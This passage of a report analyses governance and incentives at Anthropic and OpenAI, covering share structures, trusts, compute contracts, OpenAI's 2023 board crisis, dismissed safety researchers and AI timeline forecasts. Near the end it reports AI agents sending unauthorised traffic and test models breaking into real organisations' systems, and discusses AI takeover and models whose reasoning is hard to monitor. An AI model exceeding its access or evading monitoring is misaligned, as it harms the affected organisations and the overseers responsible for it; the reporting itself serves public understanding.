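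Deferring his annual pay would therefore hardly affect his incentives. The clawback policy that Nasdaq requires would affect them little more, since it doesn't cover shares a founder has owned for years.

Because the founders have equal holdings, none stands to gain much more than the others from an early release, so a quarrel about speed is more likely to be about judgement than money. Equal holdings also mean no single founder has the financial power Musk has at SpaceX or the votes Zuckerberg has at Meta.

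All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. Each would keep about 48 million shares, worth $4 billion at the listing price. Another billion would add little to the comfort of someone with $4 billion, which is some reason to think that personal wealth will not drive the founders' decisions. But the pledge doesn't necessarily make them care less about the share price, because a founder who wants $16 billion to go to medical research has as much reason to want a high price as one who plans to keep the money.

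The pledge also widens the gap between what the founders control and what they can lose. Together they own about 9% of the company, so a mistake that cost Anthropic $100 billion would cost them about $9 billion. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would lose less than $2 billion and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could keep a say over the Class F share after giving away 98%. Among other companies with unequal votes, those where this gap widened after the listing later lost more value. However, those founders mostly sold shares for their own benefit, and a founder who gives them away may have different motives.

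A founder can part with shares and still control their votes. Rijo found in the contracts that two charities that own shares in Anthropic have given Dario Amodei an irrevocable right to vote on their behalf. These votes add little while the Class F share exists, but they could matter much more after it ends, when Class A holders would have the general vote.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The fund lets public causes benefit from Anthropic's success on a scale that is rare among ordinary companies. The fund would be a poor source of compensation after a catastrophe, because its shares would lose their value if the disaster ruined the company.

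### $900 billion of computing power

Investors who can't vote can still refuse to supply more money, and Anthropic will need a great deal. Its commitments had reached roughly $900 billion by the time of the final prospectus, compared with the $800 billion usually cited in October. Nearly all of this is for computing power and related buildings and equipment. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

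Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $67 billion, slightly less than the company has to pay for computing power alone. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, so Anthropic has reason to expect more. But a company that plans on such growth can't easily accept a long delay in releasing its best model.

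For now, Anthropic could afford to stop work on a dangerous model for several months. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash before the listing, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares to the public and privately to business partners. The total of about $248 billion would cover three and a half years of payments at next year's rate, even with no revenue.

The pressure grows after the first year, when over $800 billion of the commitments falls due. Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it. A contract signed in 2026 can therefore make it expensive to slow down in 2030, when different trustees and perhaps different directors will be in office. A trustee on a one-year term can do very little about a contract that the board approved during her predecessors' terms.

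Reports differ on how much patience investors will need. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market. Mowshowitz points out that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and that a reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as the share price rose. Both could be right, since the largest bills are still to come.

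Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also become lenders and shareholders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash as rent for its chips. The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, so $10 billion of notes would grow in three years to about $13.1 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one. If Anthropic used the whole $42 billion, delaying repayment by a year would add nearly $4 billion to its debt at the lower rate.

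Google's financing rewards growth more directly. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of it depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the published contract. If a safety problem delayed a model by six months and Anthropic missed a target as a result, it could lose access to funding while also losing sales. That risk could make even a far-sighted executive hurry.

The listing weakened this pressure. Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public, which cut its remaining financing from $20 billion to $10 billion. The chip maker AMD paid $2.5 billion that would otherwise have depended on milestones in the delivery and use of its chips. As Zinner explains, Anthropic now has $12.5 billion in cash that no longer depends on meeting conditions. The $10 billion that Google may still provide is only about 1% of Anthropic's commitments. Zinner also cautions that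 suppliers' contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to push the company.

Anthropic's own strategy may be a stronger reason for speed than its contracts. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also notes that Anthropic has called for the whole industry to slow down but doesn't intend to slow down alone. The five share classes don't remove this competitive pressure, because even a founder with 50.1% of the votes and no fear of shareholders could still worry about losing to OpenAI.

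### Trustees with nothing to gain

Anthropic's first argument for the trust is that the trustees have no financial stake in the company. They own no shares and are paid only for their time and service, so they would lose no money if a delay cut the company's value by $100 billion. Even honest directors with large shareholdings can't approach such a decision in the same way. The trustees also give the company a purpose that can outlast its founders, because the trust would still choose most of the board even if the next generation of executives cared less about safety than the founders do.

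Trustees with nothing to gain may also have little to lose, since they have other careers. Shah runs a global health organisation and Richard Fontaine a national security think tank. Carelessness could still damage their reputations. For someone like Bernanke, protecting his reputation is probably a stronger motive than any fee, although it would work best for failures that the public hears about while he is alive.

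Critics also question the trustees' expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", but none of its four members in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. They were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on security. The first group of trustees included an AI safety specialist, Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 for a post in the US government.

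Generalists have some advantages as trustees. The trustees' main task is to choose directors and judge whether they are doing their job, which a former central banker may do better than a computer scientist. Bernanke has seen experts in an industry insist that a risk was under control shortly before it brought down the world's banks. Narasimhan, who sits with Liddell on the board's safety and risk committee, runs a company that must test its drugs before it can sell them. But the committee's two members, like the trustees, are not AI specialists. If the trustees rely on the directors to understand the tests, and the directors rely on the executives, oversight depends on what the executives choose to explain. The trust has a vacancy, and filling it with an experienced AI safety researcher would partly fix this.

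The hardest criticism to answer is that there is no public record of the trust ever overruling management. Supporters can reply that a good check rarely has to be used, because executives who expect the trust's directors to object may drop a bad plan before it reaches the board. That is plausible, but outsiders would not see it happen, and the public record would look the same if the trustees approved everything. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging OpenAI's safety committee.

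The clearest evidence of the trustees' influence is that they put Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan on the board. Otherwise their known role is mostly advisory. They advise the board and management on the risks and social effects of AI, and the company consults them about changes to its scaling policy. It must also notify them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently powerful model to someone else, which gives the directors they appointed a chance to object. Anthropic expected Bernanke to contribute to its research on the economy.

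In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to keep risks low. Consultation with the trustees did not prevent this. They may have agreed with the change, as many thoughtful people inside the company evidently did, or they may have objected without stopping it. The public has no account of their advice. Whenever the company changes a major safety commitment, the trust could publish a short statement of its reasons for supporting or opposing the change without revealing anything about the models.

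## What happened at OpenAI

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's board has publicly overruled management. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

### A board without shares

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Building large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake in the company, which advised investors in its contract to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

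On paper, this structure addressed both short time horizons and harm to outsiders. Most directors had no shares to sell, and the mission covered everyone an accident might hurt. But the company still needed money from investors and work from its staff, and both groups owned stakes.

Three of the board's nine members left during 2023, and nobody replaced them. With six members, the board needed only four votes to dismiss the chief executive. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora.

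Some directors had distrusted Altman for months. In winter 2022 he told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

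### Five days in November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever asked Altman to join a video call the next day. The board also asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to take over, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

On Friday the board told Altman he was fired, then announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It told Microsoft shortly before the public and gave other investors no warning. The rest of OpenAI's management learned the news from the announcement. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Brockman, three senior researchers and dozens of other staff had resigned by the end of the day. One of the three researchers, Jakub Pachocki, is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

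By Saturday, angry investors were pressing for Altman's return in what Fortune (2023) described as a "pressure campaign". An executive told staff that the dismissal came from a breakdown in communication, not from misconduct over money or safety.

Talks on Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

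On Monday more than 500 employees signed a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", ACS reported. The employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. More than 90% of the staff eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him on the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

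### Why the board lost

Many employees had a lot of money at stake that week. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, about three times its value early in the year. If Altman and most of the researchers had gone to Microsoft, the sale would probably have collapsed.

The sale can't explain all the signatures. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023 and about 770 by November, and new employees' equity didn't start vesting until they had been there a year. At least half the workforce therefore had nothing to sell. More than 300 of these newcomers must have signed, even if everyone who refused was also a newcomer. They may still have cared about what their unvested equity would be worth later, but they weren't protecting a payment due in a few weeks.

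Signing also carried little risk for employees. They would keep their jobs and equity if the board gave in, and Microsoft had promised all of them jobs at matching pay if it didn't. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how many would have left. Refusing may have been harder than signing, since it could look disloyal to colleagues and to a chief executive who might soon return.

Investors had no vote, so they had to use other kinds of pressure. Microsoft mattered most because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could hire its staff. The board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't stop him from rebuilding much of the company elsewhere with Microsoft's money. Any AI company that relies on one large supplier has a similar weakness, regardless of its charter.

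The board's conduct may have mattered as much as the money. It never gave the staff an example of what Altman had supposedly concealed. Employees who might have accepted a dismissal over safety heard from their managers that safety was not the reason. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that the board had acted within its powers and had lost trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

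In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", based largely on material from Murati. But he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

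Sutskever also recalled that executives warned OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of the charter, since a nonprofit created to benefit humanity need not always preserve its company. But it was very unlikely to persuade 770 people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, and the employees quoted it in their letter.

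The directors had thought about the long-term future of AI, but they seem to have made no plan for the days after they removed Altman. A board with a strong case, a successor who wanted the job and a prior understanding with Microsoft might have won, even with the share sale pending. Equity and investor pressure made the board's task harder, but not necessarily impossible.

### A four-year promise

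In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after setting it up. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

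Other safety researchers left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff focused on the risks of AGI had left. He said his own concerns predated the crisis, but that the removal of three safety-minded directors had strengthened them. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on those risks. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

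OpenAI's promise of computing power to the superalignment team lasted only as long as the people who had championed it stayed at the company. No contract required OpenAI to supply the computing power, and the staff who lost it had no way to enforce the promise. Longer vesting would do little to prevent this kind of failure, which is different from an executive selling shares too early.

### Vested equity and silence

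Before mid-2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to a Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes.

Most OpenAI staff then held "profit participation units", which gave them a share of future profits. OpenAI's documents gave the company power over these units even after they vested. The documents also let OpenAI decide who could take part in share sales, so an employee might keep her units but never be able to turn them into cash.

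Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he said the units he expected to lose were worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would give up so much to keep the right to criticise a former employer, especially when the public would benefit most from anything they revealed.

Altman apologised when Vox reported the terms in May 2024. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents that granted broad powers over employees' equity and carried his signature. He may have known about the terms, or he may have signed the documents without reading them closely. Either is a concern because OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on severe risks.

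On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing most of them from the ban on criticism.

OpenAI's power to cancel former employees' units resembled a British bank's clawback but served the opposite purpose. The bank recovers money from people responsible for a failure of risk management, whereas OpenAI could have used its power against a researcher who warned the public about one. The threat could work without OpenAI cancelling any units, because the company had no reason to act against former employees who stayed silent.

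In June 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (printed in VentureBeat). They asked companies not to enforce bans on criticizing them over risks, and not to punish staff who go public when internal channels fail. Any rule that lets an AI company withhold pay on safety grounds would need similar protection for staff who give warnings. Otherwise, a company could treat a warning as misconduct by calling it a breach of confidentiality.

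### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI's first plan for a new structure would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees and others objected in an April 2025 open letter, covered in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. According to Fortune, they argued that the plan would betray the nonprofit's legal duty to the public and leave the attorneys general of California and Delaware unable to protect it. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May.

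On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned the company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, worth around $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of share, Class N, whose holder appoints the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Delaware and California attached conditions to the arrangement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them, and the California Attorney General (2025) set them out in a signed memorandum.

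| Subject | What the conditions provide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board may choose to give up its Class N shares |
| Decisions on safety and security | Company directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | The conditions don't define which decisions count |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release, even of a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Only its chair has to stay off the company's board |
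| Major changes | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The memorandum gives the state notice, not a veto |

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the one for directors of other public benefit corporations, who have to balance competing interests. A director who votes to delay a model can't be accused of neglecting investors. The rule is less effective against the competitive argument for speed, because a director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

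OpenAI's charter, which the memorandum requires the company to publish, answers part of that argument. In it, OpenAI promises that if a careful, like-minded project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, and it isn't neutral after ten years of competing.

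The safety committee's powers predate the restructuring. Altman belonged to the committee until September 2024, when OpenAI reorganised it under Zico Kolter (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). California required a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve company actions on safety. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive everything its directors receive.

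However, almost the same people sat on both boards at first. Each state required only that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors who were not also on the company's board, and Kolter counts as one of them. The Foundation's other directors can therefore oversee decisions they made themselves as directors of the company. Another condition, annual training on their separate duties, seems a modest remedy.

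Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His wording is too strong, since the 2023 board did try to impose its judgement. But the board's defeat supports his concern that the nonprofit doesn't really control the company, and the directors who replaced that board have less reason to try again.

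The public has stronger legal representation at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where only the company and its shareholders can enforce the trust. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. A San Francisco court can settle disputes over California's memorandum, which neither side can end alone. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions, and senior company staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter. But these officials have elections and short terms of their own, and may not stay interested for decades.

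### Investors' returns without a cap

Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had invested, later investors had lower limits, and anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. The restructuring replaced these capped interests with ordinary shares, whose value has no limit.

A cap affects how much risk an investor wants the company to take. Suppose an investor put $10 million into OpenAI, the stake has reached its limit of $1 billion, and OpenAI could release a risky model that is equally likely to triple the company's value or destroy it. The investor would oppose the release, because the stake would end up worth either $1 billion or nothing, an average of $500 million. Without the cap, the stake could be worth $3 billion and the average would be $1.5 billion, so an investor who cares only about the average would support the release.

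A cap makes no difference to an investor whose stake is far below the limit, as was true of most of OpenAI's later investors. OpenAI had reportedly planned to raise the limits by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in about four years. Losing the caps therefore probably changed investors' incentives little at first. It could matter much more if OpenAI succeeds, because the nonprofit would have collected most of the gains above the caps.

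In exchange, the Foundation got a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That period, which ends in 2040, is much longer than any vesting period for OpenAI's staff. The warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to care whether the company survives until then. It also rewards the Foundation for very fast growth, and its payoff doesn't reflect damage that OpenAI doesn't pay for.

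Under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI could therefore end this access early by building AGI before 2030. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which is easier to pay for if its revenue keeps growing.

### Vesting, Altman's stake and a delayed listing

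In April 2025, OpenAI cut the time new employees wait for their first equity to vest from twelve months to six, and that December it removed the wait. It told staff that the change would let newcomers take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. Under these terms, Ana Ruiz, the imaginary head of research, could have resigned after eleven months and kept some equity.

Faster vesting could help safety if it means employees give up less equity when they resign in protest. It could also attract people who plan to stay for only a year. OpenAI changed its vesting terms while AI companies were competing fiercely for researchers, which suggests that recruitment mattered more to the decision than either effect. A company that lengthened vesting while its competitors did not would find it harder to hire.

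Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he later acknowledged a small indirect interest through an investment fund. The 2025 restructuring gave him no shares. For most of his time as chief executive, there would have been almost nothing to defer or claw back, yet OpenAI moved as fast as any of its rivals. He still has financial incentives, because he has large investments in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. But ambition, belief in the technology and fear of losing the race seem to explain his haste better than a wish to sell OpenAI shares.

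A stock market listing would put more pressure on the company to please investors. OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary papers for one in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). On 12 September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing the work needed on "safety and alignment" and calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

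*Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) also presents safety as Altman's reason for the delay. But in June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that OpenAI was considering the same delay because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation. Altman could have had both reasons, and the Hugging Face attack that summer may have given him a new one. Still, the earlier report makes the delay poor evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety.

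OpenAI is still private, but it depends on investors. By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Its need to sell new shares puts it under the short-term pressure that Stein described. A listing wouldn't in itself end the Foundation's control, because the company needs the Foundation's approval to create most kinds of shares that vote on directors.

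### Three researchers dismissed

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang managed safety programmes.

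OpenAI said in a statement that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

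Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The company had never run such an investigation, and the three researchers say it was writing the rules as the work went on.

Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He says he discussed the work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

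Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a September article about the Astra model, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers don't deny sharing information with outsiders as part of their work, and a company that builds dangerous models has good reason to control what information gets out. It may also be unable to publish its evidence without revealing more secrets. But an accusation without details doesn't tell employees what they may share. Three weeks earlier, Altman had promised independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and staff now have to guess how openly they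 may talk to those evaluators.

A similar dispute had followed the 2023 crisis. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign the staff letter, gave the board a memo on what he considered poor security. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information. He says that the document he was accused of leaking held nothing confidential and that the company told him the memo was a reason for his dismissal. Mowshowitz collected his claims in *OpenAI #8* and considered them serious, provided that Aschenbrenner's account was complete.

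Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In August, METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI had invited it in. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to limit such access. They ask the company to keep working with METR, avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and write clear rules for staff who deal with outside organisations.

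Their letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the sentence hundreds of employees posted in November 2023 to bring Altman back.

### One company's record

The 2023 crisis showed that legal power and owning no shares are not enough for a board to control an AI company. Researchers can't tell from the crisis how much equity contributed to the board's defeat, because the share sale, Microsoft's offer, Altman's popularity and the board's silence all affected the same people in the same week. More than 90% of the staff signed the employee letter, so even with a record of who owned what, researchers would have few non-signers to compare with those who signed.

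OpenAI's workforce was also unusual because some of the employees most worried about the company's direction had left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic. Those who remained were probably more comfortable with Altman's plans. The same letter might have gathered far fewer signatures at another company, or at OpenAI today. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees have since signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Many of them presumably own equity that a slower pace could make less valuable.

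Outsiders know so much about OpenAI because of lawsuits, leaks and former employees who risked their equity. A company with stricter secrecy and more contented staff might have made worse decisions without the public learning of them. No one knows whether OpenAI would have been safer without Altman. Microsoft might have hired most of the researchers and continued the same work without a nonprofit in control.

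## When AI risk is expected, and how long decision-makers are committed

A chief executive has less reason to worry about a danger that will probably cause harm after she leaves. According to *Chief Executive*, half of all chief executives have left by the end of their sixth year. If they leave at a steady rate, one in office today has a 79% chance of still being there in two years, 31% in ten and 10% in twenty. Whether AI leaders' horizons are too short therefore depends partly on when AI is likely to do serious harm.

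### Forecasts of fast progress

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, as does Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

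The main new evidence was a METR report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, although Anthropic redacted parts of the report. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. (She works at METR but not on that report.)

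Lifland and colleagues used six methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about itself. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would be too early.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. Early in 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo thought progress was slower than in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. By April he had moved his median date for AI that can replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Three months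 later, the group faced an acceleration that had a probability below 4% in even its most aggressive August model. A company that based its vesting periods on these forecasts would have had to revise its contracts several times.

Mowshowitz (2026) also expects fast progress but is more cautious about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under half, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

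People with short forecasts have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts also underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months generally took 6 to 18 months.

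*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., April 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. Even if their predictions were too optimistic by as much as Todd found over shorter periods, AGI would arrive between about 2030 and 2040. All three leaders could plausibly still be in charge for the first half of that period.

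### Why the effects may come later

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect slower effects. They accept that AI will keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will take much longer to change, and that this will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI might discover a drug in weeks, while the clinical trials still take years.

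They also doubt that AI research is as close to automation as many tests suggest, because most of those tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is a good reason to be careful about extrapolating from benchmarks, but METR's estimate concerns a real company's overall progress, which could double even if AI can't yet write a good paper alone.

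The two groups disagree less than their headlines imply, because even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, most workplaces could still look familiar in 2032. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allows that self-improving AI could break the pattern of slow change.

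The obstacles that delay AI's benefits won't delay every kind of harm. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, doctors willing to prescribe it and a factory to make it, but an AI agent wouldn't need any of these to break into a hospital's computers.

### Harm in months, years and decades

Attacks by AI agents could do harm within months of a decision. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Two months later, Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, said AI could take control from people within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could lose control during 2027 but probably won't.

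Even fast harm can take time to recognise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations.

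A delay of two months is short compared with the delay at British banks, where fewer than half of bad outcomes came to light within three years. But nobody can measure the delay for an undiscovered incident, so the average for AI may be much longer. Anthropic's search also suggests that the delay depends on whether anyone has a reason to look.

Other dangers would develop over several years. Lifland and colleagues worry that a company will use an AI with the wrong goals to design its successors, so that each new model inherits the problem or makes it worse. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its methods for controlling models, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If that risk were 10% and spread evenly over the decade, about 4 percentage points would fall within the next four years.

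Some harm would build up over decades. For example, hospitals might use AI to read scans and stop training doctors to do it. Older doctors could still catch the AI's mistakes for fifteen years, but then they would retire with nobody to replace them. By then, a typical chief executive who led the AI company when it began selling the product would have less than a one in five chance of still being in the job. It would also be hard to decide whose bonus to cancel, because no particular release would have caused the problem.

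People may also lose the ability to prevent a disaster before they notice it. Mowshowitz distinguishes a "Point of No Return" from a visible takeover by AI. A company could pass that point in 2027 while its share price kept rising through 2028. An executive could sell her shares in between at a very good price, so even a danger that comes soon can fall outside her financial horizon if investors notice it late.

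### Terms, shares and computing contracts

Most heads of the leading AI companies have served longer than the typical chief executive, while their employees' equity vests over ordinary periods. The table is current as of December 2026. The vesting periods shown are typical for new staff, but individual offers vary.

| Company | Chief executive's time in the post | Directors' terms | Staff vesting | When staff can sell vested shares | Computing commitments |
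|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, over 7 years | Until the OpenAI Foundation replaces them | 4 years | In sales the company arranges | Contracts with Oracle and Amazon of about 5 to 8 years |
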